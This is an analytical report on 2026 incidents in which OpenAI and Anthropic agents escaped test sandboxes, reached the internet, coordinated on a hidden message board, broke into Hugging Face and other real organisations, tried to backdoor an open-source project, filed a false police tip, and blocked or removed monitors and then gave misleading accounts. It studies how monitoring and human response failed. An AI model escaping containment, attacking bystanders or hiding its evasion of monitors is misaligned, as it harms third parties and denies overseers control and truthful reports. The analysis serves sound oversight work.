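By 26 May, agents in OpenAI's training runs had reached the internet through the package server and were leaving one another notes there. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access around then. OpenAI does not name the team in its technical report or explain whether the team was looking for this kind of behaviour, whether it wrote anything down, or whom it told.

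Unlike a security team, people who work on training might well have been asking about the model's behaviour and still have found the answer unremarkable. Models in training often cheat by finding a way to earn the reward without doing the task, and OpenAI describes patching such cheats as a constant effort. Someone who had dealt with hundreds of them could have taken the message board for another bug in a training environment. That is a guess, but it would explain why a sighting that looks so alarming now produced no response that OpenAI has described. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, treats the inaction as hard to believe, since models messaging each other or getting online should not be dismissed. The complaint is fair to make about the company, but it may be unfair to the team, which could have reported what it saw to someone else who dismissed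 it.

On Saturday 27 June, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks a network for services that will accept a connection. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

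Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The 27 June alert was one that OpenAI failed to act on. Two weeks before the breach, the tool had worked and staff had reached a largely correct description of the activity within the research network, so more monitoring would not have helped them much.

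OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. The security staff were most likely looking for an intruder and found a test, which I think is an understandable reason for their advice.

ExploitGym gave each agent a target, and the package server was not one of them. However, the test rewards models for hacking, so a port sweep during a run can look like expected behaviour. Deciding whether a model may attack something other than its target takes knowledge of the test and of the model, and the people on call may have had neither. It is also unclear who received their advice, whether anyone with authority to stop the run considered it, and whether they had heard about the sighting in May.

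They do not seem to have found the most serious part, which was that agents had gained administrator rights on the package server a day earlier. The agents kept those rights for another eight days.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server and it stopped working. An alert on 5 July, the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend, brought in incident responders. They found that somebody had taken over the server, adding an unauthorised user account, planting software and changing settings. They took it offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software. As a response to a break-in, this was quick and competent.

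The leaders of that response did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI does not explain this discrepancy. The June finding may have stayed in a closed ticket, or OpenAI may have described it in August more clearly than anyone understood it at the time. The storage that responders saved on 5 July probably still held the agents' messages, so the leaders could have learned about the board by having someone read them.

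They also had a reason to worry about the model even without knowing about the board, because agents that were supposed to be taking a test had seized control of a company server. Their repairs included revoking the agents' credentials and limiting what agents could request from the server, which suggests they knew that the agents had caused the damage. The security team needed to know how the agents had done it, and OpenAI has described what it found in detail, but its accounts contain no sign that anyone in early July tried to find out why.

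Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), which drew on a talk by OpenAI executives in early August, gave an earlier account that was more favourable to the company. It reported that OpenAI had discovered the messages in early July and shut the operation down. OpenAI later wrote in its blog post that rebuilding the server had cleared the board as a side effect. The two accounts differ on whether staff understood at the time that the agents were communicating. The later one is probably more accurate, because it is more detailed and less flattering to OpenAI.

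### Restarting the tests

Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI does not say who approved this or what they had to establish first. Engineers had by then found and blocked the flaw, rebuilt the server and withdrawn the exposed credentials. These steps, which were presumably the grounds for restarting, all concerned the server.

Rebuilding the server did not change the model, which had been trained while it could reach both the message board and the internet. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and for using improvised channels to work together. ExploitGym also still contained its 198 unsolved tasks, out of 898, and these later made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

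A small clue came on 6 July, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. OpenAI's list of events includes the attempts but does not identify who made them. If agents made them, a security engineer could reasonably have taken the failures as proof that the repair worked, while an alignment researcher would have wanted to know why the agents were still trying. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet, and that afternoon they had a new message board.

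OpenAI could have restarted more carefully without taking months. It could have run a few dozen of the unsolved tasks and had someone read what the agents wrote while they worked. It did something similar after the breach, when it held back its largest training run and used smaller runs to see how its models behaved.

### The breach and its discovery

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have been watching when the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company already had monitors that read models' written reasoning. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI mentions no alert between 5 July and 19 July in its accounts.

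A person reading what the agents wrote would have needed no special training to see that something was wrong. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Others wrote that the hacking was unethical and refused to join in.

OpenAI estimates that the monitors it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitoring better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the July events are an easy test for it. The estimate also doesn't cover how the team would have responded to the page. The people who received an alert on 27 June investigated it and left the run going.

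Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, made a routine inquiry about whether the break-in had affected its data. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that anyone there wondered whether the intruder might be one of its own models, although some of its staff had seen agents get online in May and others had seen them attack the package server in June. The people who could have made the connection worked in different teams, and none of them knew all the facts.

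The monitoring alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 Universal Time on Sunday 19 July, shortly after five in the morning in San Francisco. It concerned unusual use of accounts connected with the package server. Responders again traced the activity to ExploitGym, and this time they began stopping the tests, at 17:37. Much of that day's harm to OpenAI's own systems happened in the five and a half hours between the alert and that decision, when agents read 956 stored secrets (passwords, keys and the like) and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

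On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they told Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to a break-in, and it had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its evidence. OpenAI's report led the two companies to discover that they had been investigating the same event.

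Stopping the model completely took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that every job using that family of models had been shut down, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the model most responsible. On 29 July, more than a week into a company-wide response, it found and shut down another version from the same family, which suggests that nobody had a complete list of what was running.

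### What the company has conceded

OpenAI's blog post says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but the same sentence in the technical report says "could". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out the difference. By writing "should", OpenAI accepts that staff knew enough at the time and had a duty to act, whereas "could" means only that things might have gone differently. "Should" is the better word for 27 June, because the responders had already identified both the message board and the route into the network.

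The technical report ends with a timeline of key events that records the agents' actions to the minute. It omits the sighting in May, the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, all of which appear in the main text. The omissions may be innocent, since OpenAI calls it a list of technical events. But anyone who used it as a history of the incident would learn very little about the decisions that let the agents continue.

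On 29 September, The New York Times reported on earlier warnings by two OpenAI employees. OpenAI's two August accounts describe what teams observed and what on-call staff advised, but they record no disagreement and mention no employee who argued for a stop. Whether anyone did matters for judging the reforms. If nobody understood the danger, the company needed better information, but if someone understood it and could not get a decision, the company needed to change whose concerns reach decision-makers.

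In September, OpenAI announced a framework under which any employee can flag misbehaviour by a model for investigation and ask the company to publish the case, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Technical staff decide whether to publish. The framework might have given the late-May team somewhere to send its observation, but it is mainly for disclosure, and a report published weeks later would not have stopped a run.

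### The August rules

OpenAI's reforms address several of these failures. The company is drawing up a list of events, graded by severity, that staff must escalate. Its examples include a model trying to get round a boundary and agents coordinating across separate runs without permission. Such a rule would have required the team that saw an agent on a message board in late May to report it, however ordinary it seemed to people used to models cheating.

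OpenAI also promised to make clearer who can decide to isolate systems and notify outsiders. It took 84 days to tell Services Australia, a government agency, that OpenAI's agents had breached one of the agency's websites, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. A named person responsible for notifying victims would at least have had to explain the delay.

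Much of this was still a plan in August. OpenAI wrote that its new protocol would define the triggers and clarify the decision rights, but it did not publish the names or job titles of the people who would hold those rights. The monitoring was further along, as severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff are allowed to end the experiment concerned.

Under the 30-minute rule, they also pause the run unless they can show within that time that the alert is a false positive. On 27 June the default was to continue, and the run went on because nobody had made a case for stopping it.

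The change matters most when responders are unsure, as they usually will be half an hour into a strange event. The rule also protects the analyst if the alert turns out to be harmless, because she followed the procedure and the research group can direct its complaints at whoever wrote it.

Under the rule, responders would have had to pause the run on 27 June if "false positive" means an alert for activity that did not happen, because the port sweep did happen. But people often call an alert a false positive when they have found an explanation for it, such as "it's only ExploitGym". A responder who used the term that way could follow the rule and still make the same decision as in June. OpenAI could close this gap by requiring responders to show that the activity was within the agent's task, which the attack on the package server plainly was not.

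The rule also applies only to the most severe alerts, so its effect depends heavily on who rates their severity. In a separate account of models that work for long periods, OpenAI lists misbehaviour that its newer safeguards missed and that it judged to be of low severity. Without good reason, one model explored its user's other machines and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into other employees' machines. The low rating may have been right, but exploring a network in this way is not very different from what the 27 June alert picked up. If such behaviour is initially rated as low severity, the person who wants to stop must again prove that stopping is justified.

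A run could continue for an hour after OpenAI's monitors find something without anyone breaking the rule. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and responders then have another 30 minutes. On 11 July, the agents posted working Hugging Face credentials to the message board 26 minutes after they first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face machine. OpenAI is working towards an automatic stop, which would remove the wait.

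### Two and a half hours on 20 September

On Sunday 20 September, a research model in training was trying to identify the writer of a blog post from a set of clues, without using the internet. But it found a gap in the network filtering and asked a question of a public chatbot outside OpenAI, which answered that the capital of France was Paris. The model then sent 18 more questions, mostly about the clues. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this was the first such escape OpenAI had disclosed since announcing its reforms.

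Detection and review were fast, as described earlier, but stopping the run took much longer. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish news report based on OpenAI's account, reports that the model got its first answer at 09:50 and that a monitor raised an alert at P0, the highest severity, at 10:02. A person acknowledged the alert at 10:05, but the run did not end until 12:34. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but did not, and that staff eventually ended it by hand.

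The 30-minute rule should have covered a P0 alert. Since this alert was genuine, responders should have paused the run by about 10:32, but the run continued for two more hours. It is unclear whether anyone invoked the rule, because neither DonanımHaber nor Stan mentions it when describing OpenAI's account.

Several explanations fit the timeline. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked. Responders may have decided promptly to end the run but struggled to do it, since in August OpenAI was still building the tools to halt work quickly across the company. Or they may have spent two hours discussing whether a question about France was serious enough to interrupt training. The first problem would call for a check that the run has stopped, the second for better tools, and the third for a drill in which staff practise stopping a run before they fully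 understand it.

OpenAI was working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages do not respond. This safeguard would not have stopped the run in this incident, because someone responded within three minutes on 20 September. Acknowledging an alert does not commit anyone to a decision, so it would be safer for the run to stop unless a person actively chooses to continue it.

| Alert in 2026 | What staff did | Time from alert to stop |
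|---|---|---|
| Saturday 27 June | Traced the activity to a test and advised that stopping was not required | No stop recorded |
| Sunday 5 July | Took the package server offline and rebuilt it | Same day, with tests resuming on 7 July |
| Sunday 19 July | Began stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Sunday 20 September | Ended the training run by hand | 2 hours 32 minutes |

Detection had clearly improved. In the spring, agents had reached the internet weeks before any alert that led to a stop, while in September a monitor caught one in 12 minutes. The human response had improved less. After the monitor correctly gave the run the highest rating, staff took two and a half hours to stop it, which is a long time for a single run. The comparison with 19 July is rough, because responders that day faced a much more complicated attack.

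All four alerts came at a weekend, which may be a coincidence. OpenAI has not published its rotas. An investigator would naturally ask about weekend cover, particularly who was available with the authority and technical access to end a run.

The monitors had also made mistakes before that Sunday. OpenAI later found earlier attempts to reach the internet by the same general route. Some had produced a standard reply saying that the outside service had closed, and the monitoring system sometimes treated this as evidence that the model had failed to reach the internet. But any reply from outside suggests that the model's message had got out. Even a failed attempt is worth investigating, because it shows what the model is trying to do. A separate sensor that could have detected the unusual traffic did not cover this training environment.

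OpenAI's reasoning before the incident may have encouraged the mistake. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company's explanation that its safety case (its written argument that the work was safe) had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect "attempts that succeeded". By that standard, a failed attempt looks like evidence that the controls work. The standard addresses the security question again but leaves out what repeated failed attempts might reveal about the model.

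OpenAI's leaders acted more decisively than the first responders had. Besides pausing training, they halted testing and tool use for the company's most capable models and decided never to resume training the model involved. OpenAI also tightened the network restrictions, added detection and began testing the whole process from alert to response. This testing is the change most relevant to the two lost hours, provided that it includes the staff who respond to alerts.

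Those people had many other cases to review. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reported in late September that OpenAI and Anthropic, along with outside researchers, were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which had caused no known harm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was prioritising by severity and adding resources. With that many cases, ranking is unavoidable, so a wrong severity rating is one of the more serious errors a monitor or an analyst can make.

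### When agents weaken the monitors

In October, OpenAI found agents interfering with monitoring. On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent to prepare test tasks from employees' feedback and told it not to post messages during the work. The agent eventually took this instruction as a reason to stop a monitor's alerts from reaching people. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them. The agent truthfully told the researcher that it had sent no messages, but this concealed the fact that it had blocked the alerts.

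Three days later, another agent removed a monitor while moving software from one system to another, then reported the work as finished. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said it had not.

Neither case received a P0 rating, according to Help Net Security, and neither run stopped automatically. The 30-minute rule would therefore not have applied. The lower ratings are understandable, since both agents were doing routine engineering and no outside system was harmed. But the 30 minutes start when somebody receives a page, and an agent that blocks alerts keeps that from happening. There is therefore a good case for giving any interference with monitoring the highest rating, whatever else the agent was doing.

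Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour. The company is investigating whether the models fail to understand why monitoring matters or have a tendency to avoid it. Either way, the people supervising the agents cannot check their work by asking them about it, because each agent gave its user a misleading account of what it had done.

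OpenAI had also seen several cases in which a monitored agent started new work with monitoring switched off. In October, METR also reported gaps in the company's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI has changed the automated reviewer that its coding agents must use so that it looks for and blocks attempts to disable monitoring. The company also plans to require a written argument that monitoring is adequate for each category of work, and to automatically end any work that falls short. OpenAI staff will have to judge those arguments, and the argument behind the September training run had looked adequate until a model got past it.

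## Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken into outside systems, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. Within a day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April. The Claude models' test machines were already connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find a way to reach it.

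### A connection nobody knew about

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, built the test environments and, in at least one case, chose the name of the fictional target. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew about it until the July review. The report does not explain what the misunderstanding was or who should have closed the connection. Irregular may have thought that Anthropic wanted internet access or would block it at its own end, either of which would be an ordinary mistake between a customer and a supplier.

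Somebody could have discovered in a minute that the test machine was online by trying to load a web page from it, but each company had a reason to think that this check was unnecessary or that the other had done it. The prompt probably made things worse by stating in writing the assumption that the machine was offline, so anyone at Anthropic who read it later would have seen apparent confirmation.

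The models then searched for their targets. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack, so it found a real company with the same name and got into a database holding several hundred rows of that company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public package registry for the Python programming language. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

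These runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, long enough to span several staff shifts. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The quickest detection came from PyPI, whose security systems removed the package after about an hour. The two victims that Anthropic could reach by 30 July had noticed nothing. Hugging Face detected its own intruder, but these cases suggest that a containment institution should not rely on victims to detect intrusions.

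In April, Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. Most teams had met them by early summer, but the effort overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by third parties. The danger was that a model would use the test machines to attack someone else. The machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, so anyone assessing what an attacker could steal from the company would have ranked them as a low risk.

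### The search that missed a case

The first search used AI agents to look through 141,006 test runs, but it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, which was going to investigate. It contained a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

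SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes how that run went wrong. The model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a duplicate network address. It tried eight times to leave the task, but the environment had no working exit, so it looked for another way to finish and attacked a stranger's machine. A person watching would almost certainly have noticed the attempts to quit, but apparently there was no one to receive the request.

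Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no further cases as serious as the four.

In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. On 9 September it revised this explanation, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, editing the evidence about whether its surroundings were real. Clearer evidence that they were real barely changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now described the behaviour as reckless and the reasoning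 as biased towards continuing.

According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic had by then written to Congress blaming the misconfiguration, an explanation it later walked back. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled this better.

The diagnosis also affects who needs a warning. If the cause was a badly configured machine, Anthropic needed to tell only the supplier and the victims, which it did on 27 July. But if Mythos 5 will attack real organisations, everyone running it with its safeguards off needs to know, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing the model that same week.

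### An old decision about internet access

AISI's agents began acting against real people and organisations on 25 July, the day after Anthropic identified its first three cases. Neither Anthropic's July report nor AISI's *Incident Report* mentions a warning from Anthropic to AISI. Anthropic may have warned AISI privately, and a warning might have come too late to make a difference.

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. It deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had judged the risk of this setup acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A test designer who inherited those settings would have been following established practice.

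The agents also had no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone. AISI said such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training. It was therefore relying partly on the developer to make the model behave well, while Anthropic, in its own tests, was relying on a contractor to seal the environment. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, so AISI could not have learned of it from them.

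In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Without any help from AISI, a bystander read the code and warned publicly that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

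On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, general security monitoring that was not designed to watch tests alerted AISI to data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluation team was reading the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had ended every run within an hour of the alert. OpenAI had taken more than five hours on 19 July, in a more complicated case.

The response was quick only because the agent happened to trigger an alert by using Tor to get round some of GitHub's network restrictions. AISI had permitted ordinary internet traffic, so an agent that used nothing else might have continued until somebody read the transcript or GitHub complained. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

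Before publishing its account on 4 August, AISI told GitHub, worked with it to notify the users whom the agent had approached, and contacted other affected parties. AISI researchers later replayed the scenario and repeatedly told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, according to AISI's October paper, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

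Anthropic added that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. That may be true of the monitors it has built since July, but it is hard to believe of its earlier arrangements, which let four break-ins pass. When Anthropic tried the newer monitors on its own incidents, those that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably, but those that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. The monitor accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated, a mistake a tired analyst could also make.

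### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. Posing as a possible witness, it wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The instructions covered the obvious dangers, but a list of prohibitions covers only what its writer has imagined. Random selection could send the model to almost any page on the web, so someone needed either to choose the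 pages or to watch what the model did on them.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and only then stopped the automated process that had produced it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip because the website had marked it as spam and no investigator had seen it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

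The delay is striking because Anthropic had been searching its records for much of that time. By 9 September it had finished scanning the 481 million transcripts, which included many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The published accounts don't establish whether the police transcript was among them. Even if it was, the scan might have missed it. Staff had designed the search around the last incident, so they were looking for models that had reached the internet when they shouldn't have and then broken into something. Haiku was supposed to be online and had used a public form in the ordinary way.

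Anthropic described the tip on 9 October in a report on unintended actions during its evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes other incidents. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw that let it run commands on the server, and used the flaw to finish its calculation. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian news report that cites Bloomberg. Anthropic briefed the White House and informed each agency concerned. It judged the practical effects minimal, which seems fair for each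 case individually, but it took ten weeks to notice a harmless form and might not have noticed a harmful one any sooner.

| Test | Internet access | How the institution found out | Time from action to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's test, January | Open by mistake | Staff were gathering transcripts for METR | About seven months |
| Irregular's tests, from April | Open by mistake | OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review | Up to about three months |
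| AISI's challenge, July | Open on purpose | General security monitoring picked up Tor traffic | Up to three days |
| Haiku on random web pages, July | Open on purpose | Anthropic found it in late September | 72 days |

### What the institutions changed

Anthropic's first remedy was to pause its cybersecurity tests and build a classifier that blocks an action when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier then ends the task and alerts a person. The test therefore stops before anyone has to make a decision, unlike OpenAI's training run in September.

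People still have to judge automated flags, and Anthropic has found that they can get this wrong. In spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its staff could vet them. It froze changes for about a month from April and flagged over 10% of the environments for faults, including broken tasks and tasks that rewarded cheating. But human reviewers dismissed some of the automated flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Anthropic has not published how often this happened or how many flags each reviewer handled. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing flags.

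These dismissals could matter a lot later, because Anthropic suspects that training on faulty tasks contributed to its incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The company was more cautious about the real incidents in its September assessment, where it found no single root cause for the biased reasoning and no sign that the reasoning became more common as training went on.

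Anthropic wrote a set of practices for outside partners to fix the problem it had with Irregular. Before every evaluation, partners should verify that the environment is offline, have the model try to escape under close human supervision, and check that each task can be solved. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that there isn't any, because the instruction still applies if the sandbox is faulty. A model falsely told that there is no internet may treat everything it finds as part of the exercise.

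Anthropic asked its partners to commit to these practices, and in July it had also promised more rigorous assurance work with its suppliers. It will need that work, because a commitment alone gives Anthropic only another written assurance that somebody else has checked. The safest arrangement would be for both sides to test the connection independently and for a named person at each to record the result. Responsibility still appears to be a sensitive subject. In July Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but in its October filing for a stock market listing it attributed the open connection to a configuration error by the partner, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

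AISI chose to give its cybersecurity challenges the finer network controls it already used in all its other evaluations. Staff must now justify internet access, which used to be the default. This addresses AISI's mistake, because a decision that staff must justify each time is less likely to stay in place after the models it was made for have been replaced. AISI is also adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checking past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI later decided to run future evaluations without any internet access.

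In October Anthropic went further than its August rules and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could be confident in its safeguards. It moved some tests offline and rebuilt others to avoid real websites. It also tried its new detection tools on the incidents it had described, and they blocked every one, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). This was an easy test because Anthropic already knew what had happened in those incidents, as OpenAI did when it made its estimate for its July breach.

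Disconnecting tests from the internet works even if nobody is paying attention, but it makes them less realistic, and some abilities, such as searching the web, are hard to test offline. A later Anthropic post, quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, describes a pause on "many" evaluations with internet access, with live monitoring for web-search tests that still need it. Such exceptions are reasonable, but somebody has to approve each one and keep it under review, and AISI had fallen short on this. The pause also doesn't cover Anthropic's everyday use of its own models, where one of the October cases happened. Mythos 5, working for a company researcher, used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying.

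### METR's review of the risk report

During these investigations, METR was assessing Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covers the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they had a lower opinion of its monitoring than they would have had from the public evidence alone.

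The review was fairly light and drew only on the internal version of the report, so the three reviewers judged Anthropic's argument but could not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

A company can reach a correct conclusion through weak checks, but a clean result is little evidence of safety when the check would probably have come out clean anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that a company's checks catch 30% of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. If the checks find nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to about 3.6%. If another company's checks caught 95% of dangerous models, the same result would lower the chance to about 0.3%. Both companies could truthfully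 report a low risk, but the first company's risk would be low almost entirely because it was low before the checks.

If the starting chance rises to 30% as models improve, a clean result from the weak checks lowers it only to 23%, while one from the strong checks lowers it to about 2%. A company with weak checks would see the same reassuring result as before, and the executives who judge whether a Risk Report is adequate, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, could approve the new report as they had approved the last one.

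Anthropic's own incidents support METR's doubts about detection. Models broke into real systems in January and April, and nobody at the company knew about it by 15 July, the date that the Risk Report covers. The break-ins were far from catastrophic, so they don't contradict the low rating, but they show that Anthropic's checks could miss serious misbehaviour for months. The argument that METR found most convincing will also be the first to weaken as models improve. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that models' abilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may already be better at acting covertly than it believes.

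METR had much more access for its second review, which covered the section on AI-automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had not concluded at the time.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a direct reply to the October review. In its stock market filing six days later, it similarly acknowledged that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. In November Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded to a separate METR study of how fast the company is progressing. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that reviewers get a clearer picture when they have more access,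 according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. The study found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which leaves less time to improve the checks while the systems' limited capabilities are still a reason for confidence.

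## How aircraft carriers and naval reactors divide work and train staff

In OpenAI's 2026 incidents, somebody often knew the important fact but worked in the wrong team, or saw the danger without clear authority to stop the run. The US Navy has dealt with similar problems for decades on its aircraft carriers and in its nuclear reactor programme. Both have unusually good safety records, and researchers have studied them for methods that others could copy. David Robinson had workplaces of this kind in mind when he urged AI companies to hire people from aviation and nuclear power.

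### One landing

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) is the best-known account of carriers. The three researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, drew on their time aboard two ships, which they followed from training off California to the South China Sea.

A jet landing on a carrier has to catch a cable with its tail hook. Four engines below deck control how hard the cables pull, and the crew must set them for each aircraft's speed and weight. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can tear out the hook, and if it is too light, the aircraft rolls off the end of the deck into the sea.

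As a jet approaches, the crew identifies it and works out the setting for the arresting gear. Separate teams in different compartments then set the gear's four engines by hand, so a slip by one team affects only one engine. All four could be wrong together only if the tower made the mistake, and the tower has its own checks. The crew also repeats the settings in the flight control room and at the landing signal officer's station on deck. Up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening on the same channel. The talk sounds like noise to a visitor, but experienced sailors react almost instantly to anything that departs from the expected routine.

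By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had made 250,000 such landings, which took about a million engine settings, without a recorded setting error that cost an aircraft. Experienced crew estimated that the whole fleet had suffered six or seven errors that serious in twenty years, from which Rochlin and his co-authors put the rate at about one per million settings. At that rate, a ship would have a 37% chance of getting through a million settings without one, so *Enterprise* may have been no better than the rest of the fleet. The Navy also did not record errors that someone corrected in time, so these figures don't show how often the checks were needed or which of them did the most good.

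Such checks work best when people make them independently. Suppose each of three people misses one wrong setting in ten. If they check separately, only one in a thousand will get past all three. If the second and third just confirm what the first told them, the team still misses one in ten. Several people were involved in the restart in the invented AI case, but most of them relied on someone else's summary.

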